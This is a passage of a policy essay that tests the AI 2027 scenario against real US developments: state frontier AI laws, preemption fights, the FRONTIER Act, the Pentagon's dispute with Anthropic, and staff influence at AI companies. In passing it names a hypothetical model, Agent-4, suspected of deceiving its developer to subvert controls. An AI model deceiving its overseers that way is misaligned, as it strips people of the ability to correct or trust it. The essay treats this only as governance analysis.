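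Congress can act within days in an emergency, but then it tends to give the President more power. It authorised military force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and later Presidents relied on that vote for two decades. Secrecy also strengthens the President. Congress paid for the Manhattan Project while most of its members had no idea what it was. In AI 2027, all 50 officials in the silo work for the executive branch, so a senator who might want to restrict Agent-2 wouldn't know about it.

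Even the White House may learn of a new AI model late. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, a newsletter issue from June 2026, quotes the policy specialist Dave Kasten as saying that Anthropic had used its Mythos model internally for about a month before the US government knew of it. Officials probably know less than AI 2027 assumes, which makes it even harder for Congress to keep up.

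Courts also defer to the executive on national security. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court largely left the executive branch to decide who gets a security clearance. An OpenBrain researcher who lost a clearance for sympathising with AI safety would have a weak case.

Judges have been less deferential about property. President Truman seized the country's steel mills on 8 April 1952, during the Korean War. A federal judge blocked the seizure three weeks later, and the Supreme Court struck it down on 2 June, eight weeks after it began, which is fast enough to matter even in AI 2027. But the steel companies had lost control of their own mills and could afford good lawyers. Nobody has an equally clear case against a company for training a dangerous model on its own computers. The courts are therefore much more likely to stop the President from seizing a datacentre than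 to stop OpenBrain from using one.

If nobody can make new rules during the crisis, the country has to rely on the rules it already has. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) listed 65 capabilities a government might need in an AI crisis, and rated 13 of them against a range of scenarios. They judged that in the vast majority of cases, a government couldn't use the capability in time unless it had prepared. Governments seemed least ready for loss of control over an AI and for power grabs, and readier for biological and cyber attacks. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. The study was a small pilot with at most two ratings per item, and the researchers treat its results as tentative, but they fit the view that a legislature has to act early if it is to act at all.

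### What the states have passed

Three states were early to pass laws on frontier AI (the most capable models), but none of these laws was in place when AI 2027 came out in April 2025.

*New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade news site The Paypers, summarises state rules for AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks too, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation reach $1 million, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company covered. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier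 developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

None of the three lets a state official halt a training run. The Illinois audits come closest to a real constraint, but Transformer points out that they check only whether a company follows its own safety framework. An auditor could catch OpenBrain breaking a published promise to pause, but OpenBrain decides what to promise. The audits also don't start until 2028, after the Committee votes on Agent-4 in October 2027.

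The reporting deadlines would become nearly useless at the scenario's later speeds. Agent-4 makes algorithmic research 50 times as fast, so OpenBrain would do about five months' worth of research in New York's 72 hours and two years' worth in California's 15 days. With a threefold speedup, roughly the current level if METR's main estimate is right, it would do about six weeks' worth in 15 days, which is a reasonable time to wait for a report.

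These laws could still make it harder to keep the silo secret, a power of the states that AI 2027 underrates. A company with a legal duty to report incidents can't simply choose to keep everything about its newest model secret. The federal government could try to get around the reporting duty by classifying information about the model's capabilities, and federal secrecy law would probably prevail over a state reporting rule. But federal officials would have to decide to classify it, and a state attorney general could challenge that decision.

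The number of state AI laws is a poor guide to how much they constrain anyone. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-wing Democrats, counted around 100 AI measures that 38 states adopted that year. At the end of that year, the Institute for Law & AI judged that the state AI laws then in effect put no significant burden on developers.

States could probably do more to slow AI through land, electricity and taxes. By June 2026, New York's legislature had passed a one-year moratorium on datacentres, and the governor of Illinois had suspended tax breaks for them. However, labour unions had helped defeat datacentre restrictions in Illinois, Colorado, Maine and Pennsylvania. Companies can also build in another state, and a ban on new construction leaves existing chips running. In AI 2027, OpenBrain trains its 2027 models mostly in datacentres it began building in 2025 and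 2026, so a moratorium passed now would come too late. It would matter more if AI took until 2030 to reach the same level.

### Could the White House sweep the state laws away?

Congress has so far failed to block state AI laws. In May 2025 the House voted to bar states for ten years from enforcing almost any law aimed at AI. Supporters then renamed the measure a "temporary pause", cut it to five years and tied it to federal broadband money. The Senate still voted 99 to 1 to drop it.

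The White House tried again to block state AI laws that autumn, with an addition to the annual defence bill. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reports that Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) called the failed attempt the second major defeat of the year.

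President Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws, but an order can't override a state law by itself, as the law firm Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* explains. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* says the Commerce Department must identify a law, the Justice Department must sue, and a court must grant an injunction. Each step takes time, and a judge makes the final decision.

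The first target was a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems, the only state law that the order named. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the suit, arguing that the law violates the Constitution's equal protection guarantee. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes this as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. Even if the court struck down the entire law, this would not change what OpenBrain could train, because the law governs how AI systems treat people.

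In March 2026 the White House also sent Congress a framework for replacing state rules with national ones. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) warned that it could fail for lack of consensus. Some of the resistance came from Republicans. Byron Donalds, then the front-runner for the party's nomination for governor of Florida, said he disagreed with Trump on the issue.

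Kokotajlo and colleagues were therefore wrong to treat pre-emption as a favour the White House could readily grant, and Congress didn't defer to the White House at all on this issue. Senate Republicans needed seven Democrats to beat a filibuster, so neither party could pass much alone. But that gridlock also helps OpenBrain, because it can carry on without a new statute, while the President needs one to override the states and safety advocates need one to stop a training run.

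### Subpoenas, hearings and bills

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has gone further than any other federal body in demanding information. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

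In AI 2027, federal subpoenas first appear a year later, when AI is far more capable. The real government began asking questions sooner, but the FTC's inquiry is about consumer protection, and a model used only inside a company has no consumers. The commission would have a better case if a company had misled its customers about safety. Even then, an FTC investigation isn't much of a check on the White House, because the President appoints the commissioners.

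Senators questioned witnesses in public at the Senate's September 2026 hearing. A hearing places no duties on a company, but a committee can use what it learns to write a bill, and the Senate was already working on one that month. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report of a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws. Two weeks later, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that Congress could plausibly pass only one AI measure before the November elections, a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

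The most detailed proposal comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, who released the Great American AI Act as a draft in June. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July they introduced its frontier provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act, with three sponsors from each party. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no action since the bill went to two House committees on 23 July.

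Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in September. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Casar has since called for the next Congress to prioritise a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. In the scenario, OpenBrain has been using AI to build better AI since early 2026, so even the narrower ban would end its main project.

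| Measure | Main power | Status, December 2026 | Could it stop or slow an internal training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Published frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | In force | No, but it could help expose one |
| New York RAISE Act | Published frameworks, 72-hour incident reports, fines | In force from 1 January 2027 | No, but it could help expose one |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits against the company's own framework | In force from the start of 2027; audits from 2028 | Only if the company has promised to pause |
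| FTC inquiry | Compels documents and testimony | Under way | Not directly |
| Senate hearing | Public questioning | Took place in September 2026 | No |
| Senate draft | Duty of care; power to block unsafe models | Draft | Possibly, though it seems to be aimed at releases |
| FRONTIER Act | Emergency orders to suspend a model | In House committees | Yes, for 45 or 90 days at a time |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Outlaws superintelligence; pauses advanced development | Introduced | Yes |

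Every measure that could clearly stop a training run is still a bill. By that test, AI 2027 is right so far that Congress stays on the sidelines, and right that the states can't stop OpenBrain.

### What if the FRONTIER Act had been law?

The FRONTIER Act's definition of a "critical safety incident" fits the scenario's crisis unusually well. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it includes the theft of model weights, which would cover China's theft of Agent-2. It also includes what the safety team suspects of Agent-4: a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, outside a designed test, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

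OpenBrain would have to report such incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill allows 72 hours for the report, down from 15 days in the June draft. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports, so people outside the executive branch would know about the incidents. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside verifier with access to their unredacted records. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce.

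The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or internal use, as the worried researchers ask the Oversight Committee to do. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. Fines for violations would be up to $10 million a day, or $450 million over the 45 days of a provisional order. OpenBrain spent $100 billion on datacentres by late 2025, so the fine might not deter it, but wilful violations would also be crimes.

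This would still leave the decision with the executive branch, and the Secretary could plausibly read the verifier's referral and do nothing. The Secretary works for a President who thinks that slowing down means losing to China, and the evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial. A 45-day halt would also use up about three quarters of OpenBrain's two-month lead over DeepCent.

But the White House would have less freedom than it has in AI 2027. The bill makes these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to justify each order at a hearing if the company asked for one, federal judges in Washington could review the order, and Congress would receive a copy. The bill is the best example of how a legislature could influence a decision made in a crisis by acting beforehand, even if it takes no part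 in the decision itself.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers over catastrophic risk, and is aimed at laws like SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. Trahan's office said that states' frontier laws would be "federalized" under the June draft, but Roll Call found nothing in the text that distinguished this from pre-emption. So Congress may still give the White House the pre-emption it wants, in exchange for federal rules that could stop a model.

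The bill's timing is also a problem. It gives regulators 180 days to write the rules for safety frameworks and for licensing verifiers. If the President signed it in mid-March 2027, those rules would be due in mid-September, the same month Agent-4 arrives in the scenario.

### The new Congress

Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January 2027 (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026), the same month that OpenBrain first keeps a model to itself in the scenario. AI was rarely a headline issue in the campaign, but technology stocks lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote, so at least some investors seem to expect Congress to matter.

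Congress will be much less deferential with the opposition in charge of its committees. Committee chairs can subpoena companies and officials before any leak, without Republican votes. They will also have some control over spending. In AI 2027, the government gains more control over OpenBrain through a Defense Department contract, which Congress has to fund. A new federal budget year begins on 1 October 2027, the same month the scenario's Oversight Committee votes.

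Congress would find it harder to stop a training run, because that requires a law, which needs either the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The President could still block a ban in 2027, but would find it much harder to hide Agent-2 from Congress for nine months.

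## Would the government work with the leading AI company or fight it?

If Congress can't stop a training run in time, a lot depends on how the White House and the leading company get on. In AI 2027 they get on fairly well. Most of the government's control over OpenBrain comes from a single defence contract, which the company keeps agreeing to tighten.

Kokotajlo and colleagues give the contract a "DX" rating, the Pentagon's highest priority, and OpenBrain announces it quietly. During 2027 the contract expands to include the stricter security terms, the clearance rules and finally the Oversight Committee. Some of the security measures spread to the trailing companies, and in August officials and OpenBrain agree on an emergency shutdown system for datacentres.

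In AI 2027, the government wiretaps OpenBrain's staff and, after the leak, tells the public that the company had been out of control until officials stepped in. Even so, OpenBrain's leaders never refuse a government demand, and nobody sues. The only open resistance comes from employees, whose protests save the chief executive's job.

### What does the Defense Production Act permit?

The DX rating comes from the DPA, which lets the President put a defence order ahead of a supplier's other customers. A company that normally sells the product generally has to accept the order, and the Act protects it from lawsuits by the customers it keeps waiting. The President can also allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, lend money to suppliers, and demand information from them. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Act to require developers to report on their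 largest training runs. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

So if OpenBrain needed more computing power, the President would have a fairly good case for making cloud providers serve it first, but a much weaker one for taking datacentres from their owners. The original Act of 1950 allowed the President to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. It was still in force when Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, but the government conceded in court that he hadn't met its conditions. A President who wanted to give rivals' datacentres to OpenBrain in 2027 would have to argue that "allocating" a facility includes permanently transferring it to a competitor, and the owners would reply that this is the power Congress let lapse.

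OpenBrain's rivals would also want to be paid, and the Fifth Amendment requires the government to give just compensation for property it takes. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has spent $100 billion on its datacentres by late 2025 and at least doubles them during 2026. The transfer would raise its share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%, so its rivals would give up one and a half times as much compute as OpenBrain already had. At similar prices, that is about $300 billion of equipment.

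In the slowdown ending, the President also uses the DPA to close the rivals' AGI projects. But the Act contains no clear power to forbid research, and he could probably only cut off the projects' supply of chips. The plan works only because the companies' leaders cooperate, so the DPA matters less than it seems to and mostly gives legal form to a deal that six companies and the President have already made.

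Any one of the five leaders could spoil the deal by going to court. If each had a 90% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, all five would agree only 59% of the time. In practice their decisions would be linked, because a chief executive who saw four rivals join the project wouldn't want to be left out. But a single successful lawsuit would also show the others that they could have got better terms.

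### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The real Pentagon began working directly with a leading AI company well before late 2026. The facts below come mainly from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's model, in 2024. Anthropic passed an 18-month vetting process for a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025, three months after AI 2027 came out, the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

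Anthropic's terms for military customers prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law didn't account for what AI could do with data about Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

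The two men met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that he had many other suppliers, none of whom would ever hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other federal agency. He warned that he might instead use the DPA to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

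He never tried it, so no court has ruled on whether the DPA allows it. A supplier can usually reject an order for something it doesn't sell, and Anthropic didn't sell unrestricted use of Claude. The Pentagon could have answered that it wanted the same product, because the two restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them or to see what the military asked Claude to do. An order to retrain the model to stop refusing certain requests would have been harder to defend, because Anthropic would have had to make something new.

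Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the transition. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March. It was the first applied to an American company, according to *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Mayer Brown.

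Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures within three weeks, and on 27 August she ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that Hegseth had no authority to order the wider boycott. By then the government had largely dropped its argument that Anthropic might have a backdoor into Claude, and relied mainly on a lack of "trust". Lin also said that the Pentagon could buy AI from whomever it liked.

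The Pentagon won the other case. In April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case, because it was reluctant to manage the military's AI supply during a war. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, two of the three judges suggested at the hearing that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier were enough to justify the designation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the same two judges upheld it on 25 September. They held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

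For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but it can't order contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic unless a higher court overturns Lin's ruling. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the September decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November.

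In AI 2027, the government controls OpenBrain mainly through a contract, which is a weakness in the scenario because a company can turn a contract down. Anthropic's was worth at most $100 million a year, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth's main leverage was over Anthropic's other customers. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm, and it estimated that the full set of measures against it would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. A future OpenBrain would find it hard to refuse new terms if the courts let the government threaten losses on that scale. Otherwise, it could give up its defence work and carry on training.

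### Cooperation continued during the dispute

On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, the Pentagon official who had written the case against Anthropic emailed Amodei about a new contract. "I think we are very close here," he wrote. The two sides never closed that deal, but they soon came back together because of a more capable model.

Anthropic announced Mythos in April, after briefing senior officials in several agencies, and offered the model for defensive cybersecurity work. Within days Amodei was discussing "opportunities for collaboration" with the White House. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were starting to use the model. Transformer reported that by June the NSA was using it for offensive hacking, possibly with Anthropic employees working inside the agency. This is quite close to the scenario's February 2027, when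 the government takes notice of Agent-2 because of its hacking skills, except that the government sends staff to OpenBrain in the scenario, while Anthropic may have been sending staff to the government.

In June, Trump also signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of frontier models and early government access to models with advanced hacking abilities. He had pulled the order at the last minute the week before. His chief of staff, the Treasury Secretary and the National Cyber Director revived it over the objections of David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the best known of the tech industry figures who had advised Trump on AI. In AI 2027, by contrast, the President defers to his advisers from the tech industry at the equivalent moment.

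Dave Kasten called the order's 30-day review period a reasonable compromise, but asked what the government would learn about models that companies use only internally. OpenBrain's most important models would be among these. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, thought the order was a mistake. He saw it as the groundwork for a licensing system and objected that the administration was classifying the details of how a "voluntary" scheme would work. OpenAI said it would comply, and proposed mandatory tests of the most capable models, so long as the testers couldn't block a release.

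Transformer relays reports from the same week that senior officials had discussed acquiring government stakes in the major AI companies, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested to Trump that OpenAI could voluntarily hand over some shares. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go much further by taxing the largest companies 50% of their stock to create a public wealth fund. AI 2027 doesn't consider partial ownership. In its soft nationalisation, the government gains control without owning shares, but a minority stake might not bring much control. At Anthropic's valuation of $900 billion, 10% of the company would be worth $90 billion but wouldn't by itself entitle an official to see an unreleased model. The stake would give the Treasury a reason to want the company to keep growing, which could make the White House less willing to order a pause.

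The most recent example of cooperation came on 5 December. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the two companies announced that unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They didn't name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court, but the lawsuit evidently didn't stop it from telling the government about a serious security problem.

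AI 2027 is right that companies would take this kind of discovery to the executive branch. But in the scenario, the public and America's allies aren't told for months. In reality, the companies published a statement, and Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery after a briefing from the US, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The companies had a practical reason to publish, because everyone who relies on the affected cryptography has to replace it. A company that had trained a much better AI researcher would have no such reason to tell anyone.

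### Does the conflict refute the scenario?

| Step in AI 2027 | Scenario date | Closest real event by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon contracts OpenBrain directly | Late 2026 | Anthropic's agreement of up to $200 million, July 2025 |
| OpenBrain briefs officials on an unreleased model | February 2027 | Anthropic's briefings on Mythos, by April 2026 |
| The President considers nationalisation and puts it off | February 2027 | Reported talk of equity stakes, June 2026 |
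| Military and intelligence staff join the company's security team | February 2027 | None known |
| Everyone who works on the models needs a clearance | May 2027 | None known; companies hold clearances for classified work |
| The White House plans to use the DPA against trailing companies | August 2027 | Hegseth threatens to use it on Anthropic, February 2026 |
| A joint committee oversees the company | October 2027 | None; voluntary testing from June 2026 |

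One reading of these events is that AI 2027 got the relationship wrong. Anthropic refused a government demand when AI was far less capable than Agent-4, and over only two clauses. The government responded by pushing the company away instead of putting its own people inside. The dispute was also different. In the scenario, the government wants to control how OpenBrain protects and develops its models, whereas Hegseth wanted fewer limits on how the military used Claude. Nothing he demanded would have given an official a say in what Anthropic trained next.

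On another reading, the dispute is an early, clumsy stage of the tightening government control in AI 2027. Hegseth complained that "unelected tech executives" shouldn't decide what the military does. In a footnote to the slowdown ending, Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine a President who resents a chief executive's power over AI for much the same reason ("Nobody voted for him") and plans an executive order to take it back. Hegseth also turned to the DPA eighteen months before the White House does in the scenario.

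The Pentagon could do without Anthropic in February because rival companies' models were nearly as good. In AI 2027, the government has no comparable alternative to OpenBrain's Agent-4. Officials became interested in Anthropic again in April, once Mythos could do things they badly wanted, which suggests that a government will put up with a company it dislikes if it needs the model enough. However, Lin had suspended the blacklisting on 26 March, so agencies might have gone back to Anthropic anyway.

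The second reading explains the government's behaviour better. The government wanted the most capable models, disliked private companies setting terms, and moved towards more testing over the objections of people who wanted less. But AI 2027 still seems wrong to assume that the leading developer will give way every time, since Anthropic risked billions of dollars rather than do so. The scenario should have included at least one serious refusal and the government's response.

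The government's next demands would help most in telling which of the two readings is right. If officials ask for a say over internal deployment, security clearances for ordinary researchers, or their own staff on a security team, they are following the path the scenario describes. More quarrels over terms of use or criticism in the press would point to an ordinary dispute between a customer and a supplier, made worse by politics.

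How the government treats companies that cooperate also matters. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal just as Anthropic was losing its place. If OpenAI gets steadily stricter terms as its models improve, the government is tightening control across the industry. If the government leaves OpenAI alone, Hegseth was probably making an example of one company. The best test would come if a single developer pulled well ahead, because the Pentagon could no longer threaten to switch to a competitor. Another lawsuit wouldn't settle much, since we should expect more of them under either reading.

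### A single national project

The slowdown ending resembles a rival proposal, in which the United States would combine its best AI researchers and most of its chips in one government-led project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted such a project by 2027 or 2028 in *Situational Awareness* (2024), partly because he thought no start-up could protect superintelligence from foreign spies. The same year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

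The best argument for a single project is that it would end the race between American companies, so the remaining one could be careful. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain spends October 2027 replacing Agent-4 with a weaker and safer model, and DeepCent catches up. OpenBrain then gets its American rivals' chips through a merger, which gives it five times DeepCent's compute, and it gradually regains its lead. Without the merger, OpenBrain might have lost the race by stopping to replace Agent-4.

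But merging everything is harder than the plan suggests. In AI 2027, the US has about 70% of the world's AI compute, but OpenBrain can easily use only 50% of the world total because the rest is scattered, tied up in critical services or hard to secure. The effect on security is also mixed. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that China's centralisation improves DeepCent's protection but also creates a single point of failure. An American project would have the same problem, because a spy inside it could steal everything at once.

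The government would also give up bargaining power. Hegseth could tell Amodei that he had plenty of other suppliers, but a Defense Secretary who quarrelled with the only project would have no other supplier. If he disagreed with its engineers about whether a model was safe, no competing American laboratory could give him a second opinion. The merger could also frighten China, which in the scenario considers going to war if it can't get a mutual slowdown.

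Staffing would probably be the biggest obstacle to a national project, which would need clearances for thousands of researchers, many of them foreign. AI 2027 allows two months, whereas Anthropic's facility clearance alone took eighteen. The government would also have to recruit from Anthropic while still officially treating it as a supply chain risk. Officials could have dropped that label after Lin's ruling, but a senior Pentagon official publicly confirmed that it still applied, according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. A President could remove the label quickly in an emergency, but he would then need voluntary cooperation from executives who had seen the government apply it to a company after it said no.

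## How would people inside the leading company act?

By the time the Oversight Committee votes on Agent-4, people at OpenBrain have already determined most of what the Committee can know. AI 2027 assumes that OpenBrain leads its American rivals by three to nine months, that it keeps its best models for its own research, that its leaders carry on when the safety team's evidence is ambiguous, and that the public learns of the danger from a single leaked memo.

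These assumptions depend on each other. A company with a comfortable lead can keep a model to itself at little risk, and a company that hides its models has more to fear from a leak. If the assumption about the lead is wrong, the others become less plausible.

### Does one company lead by three to nine months?

AI 2027 introduces OpenBrain's lead in a parenthesis, then gives a reason for it to last. OpenBrain trains its models above all to help with AI research, so each model helps it build the next one sooner. A rival with weaker models does slower research and falls further behind.

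When the team checked its 2025 predictions, it found the top American companies zero to two months apart, and 2026 looks similar. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October. Anthropic, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), dates its internal model's discovery of the core algorithm to 16 October. The two companies also separately found the cryptographic weaknesses they announced in December. They may have chosen the same problems because each had heard what the other was doing, but matching results twice in two months would be unlikely if either company had a lead of even three months.

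Public models are close too, and their ranking depends on the test. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that version and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Google is harder to place because its Gemini 4 is among the strongest public models, but it had no part in the October or December announcements. It may be somewhat behind, or it may just have announced less.

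AI 2027 offers a good explanation for small gaps between AI companies. Many of OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation, and its employees go to parties and share homes with people from other AI companies. The scenario uses this to explain how secrets reach Beijing, but they would reach rival companies in San Francisco first. OpenBrain doesn't tighten its security until well into 2027, so a large lead is more plausible after that than before.

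One company could also pull ahead if AI speeds up its research more than its rivals'. If Anthropic progressed at twice the old pace and a rival at one and a half times, the gap between them would grow each year by six months of progress at the old pace. METR found a doubling at Anthropic but did not study the other companies from the inside, so nobody outside those companies knows whether their speedups differ from Anthropic's.

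### Would it keep the best model to itself?

In AI 2027, OpenBrain cites safety when it withholds Agent-2 but mainly wants the model for research. A footnote adds that the model is still improving quickly with further training, so there is no particular reason to turn it into a product yet, and that a few months often pass between internal results and a release anyway.

OpenBrain releases Agent-1 and Agent-3-mini when competitors catch up. It can withhold a model for six months if rivals are that far behind, but if they were only a month behind, it would soon lose customers to a product worse than the one it was withholding.

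The real companies do withhold models. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). By November it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic also kept Mythos in-house at first, and the cryptographic discoveries came from unreleased models.

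AI companies boast about their unreleased models. When an internal model refuted a famous conjecture, Anthropic announced it within weeks. A company that wants customers, recruits and investors has good reasons to show off its best work, and AI 2027 gives this motive too little weight. In the scenario, 250 people know what Agent-2 can do, whereas anyone who reads the news in December 2026 knows that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models that can do original mathematics.

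It is much harder for outsiders to tell how much those models speed up AI research. Anthropic gave METR far more access than the single week OpenBrain allows its outside evaluators, but then redacted most of the key evidence. The scenario is closest to reality on this point. In both, outsiders can see that the models are good, but must rely on the company's account of what it does with them.

Faster research would widen this gap even if nobody decided to keep more secrets. When Agent-4 arrives, with its multiplier of 50, overall progress is about 25 times as fast as it would be without AI. A routine one-month delay before release would then leave the public behind by about two years of progress at the pace without AI. An ordinary release process would therefore be enough to create the silo at the scenario's pace.

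### How much power do the staff have?

AI 2027 gives the company's staff little power in May 2027 but a lot in October. In May, clearance rules force some employees out, which hurts the company only somewhat because AI already does so much of the work. In October, employee protests save the chief executive's job.

The obvious precedent is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid". Fortune (2024) identifies Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a board member, as the leader of the effort to remove him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days, and most of the board left.

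OpenAI's staff won because they could leave and take the company's expertise with them. They also had money at stake, since a pending share sale valued the company at about $86 billion and depended on it staying intact. They used their power to protect a popular leader and a growing business from directors who had lost confidence in him. The episode is a good precedent for the protest scene, but it gives little reason to expect employees to force a company to slow down.

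It also fits late 2027 less well than it seems to. In the scenario, most of the humans at OpenBrain can't usefully contribute to its research by June, and in October 300,000 copies of Agent-4 would keep working if the staff walked out. The White House would have little reason to worry about losing their labour, though it might worry about what angry employees would tell reporters. If AI does automate research, employees will be less able to stop the work, and their influence will depend more on what they could reveal.

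That gives a company more reason to control what they say. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, though he expected the refusal to cost him equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. In October 2026 OpenAI parted ways with three researchers, telling CBS News that they had broken "the trust essential to our work" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that all three worked on safety and that OpenAI accused them of giving confidential company information to an outside AI safety organisation (relayed in Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026).

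This is quite close to the scenario's purge, but the important difference is that OpenBrain removes people because of what they might do, while OpenAI says it acted on what these three had done. A company can reasonably dismiss someone for passing on trade secrets, but the effect on colleagues wondering whether to consult an outside expert may be much the same either way.

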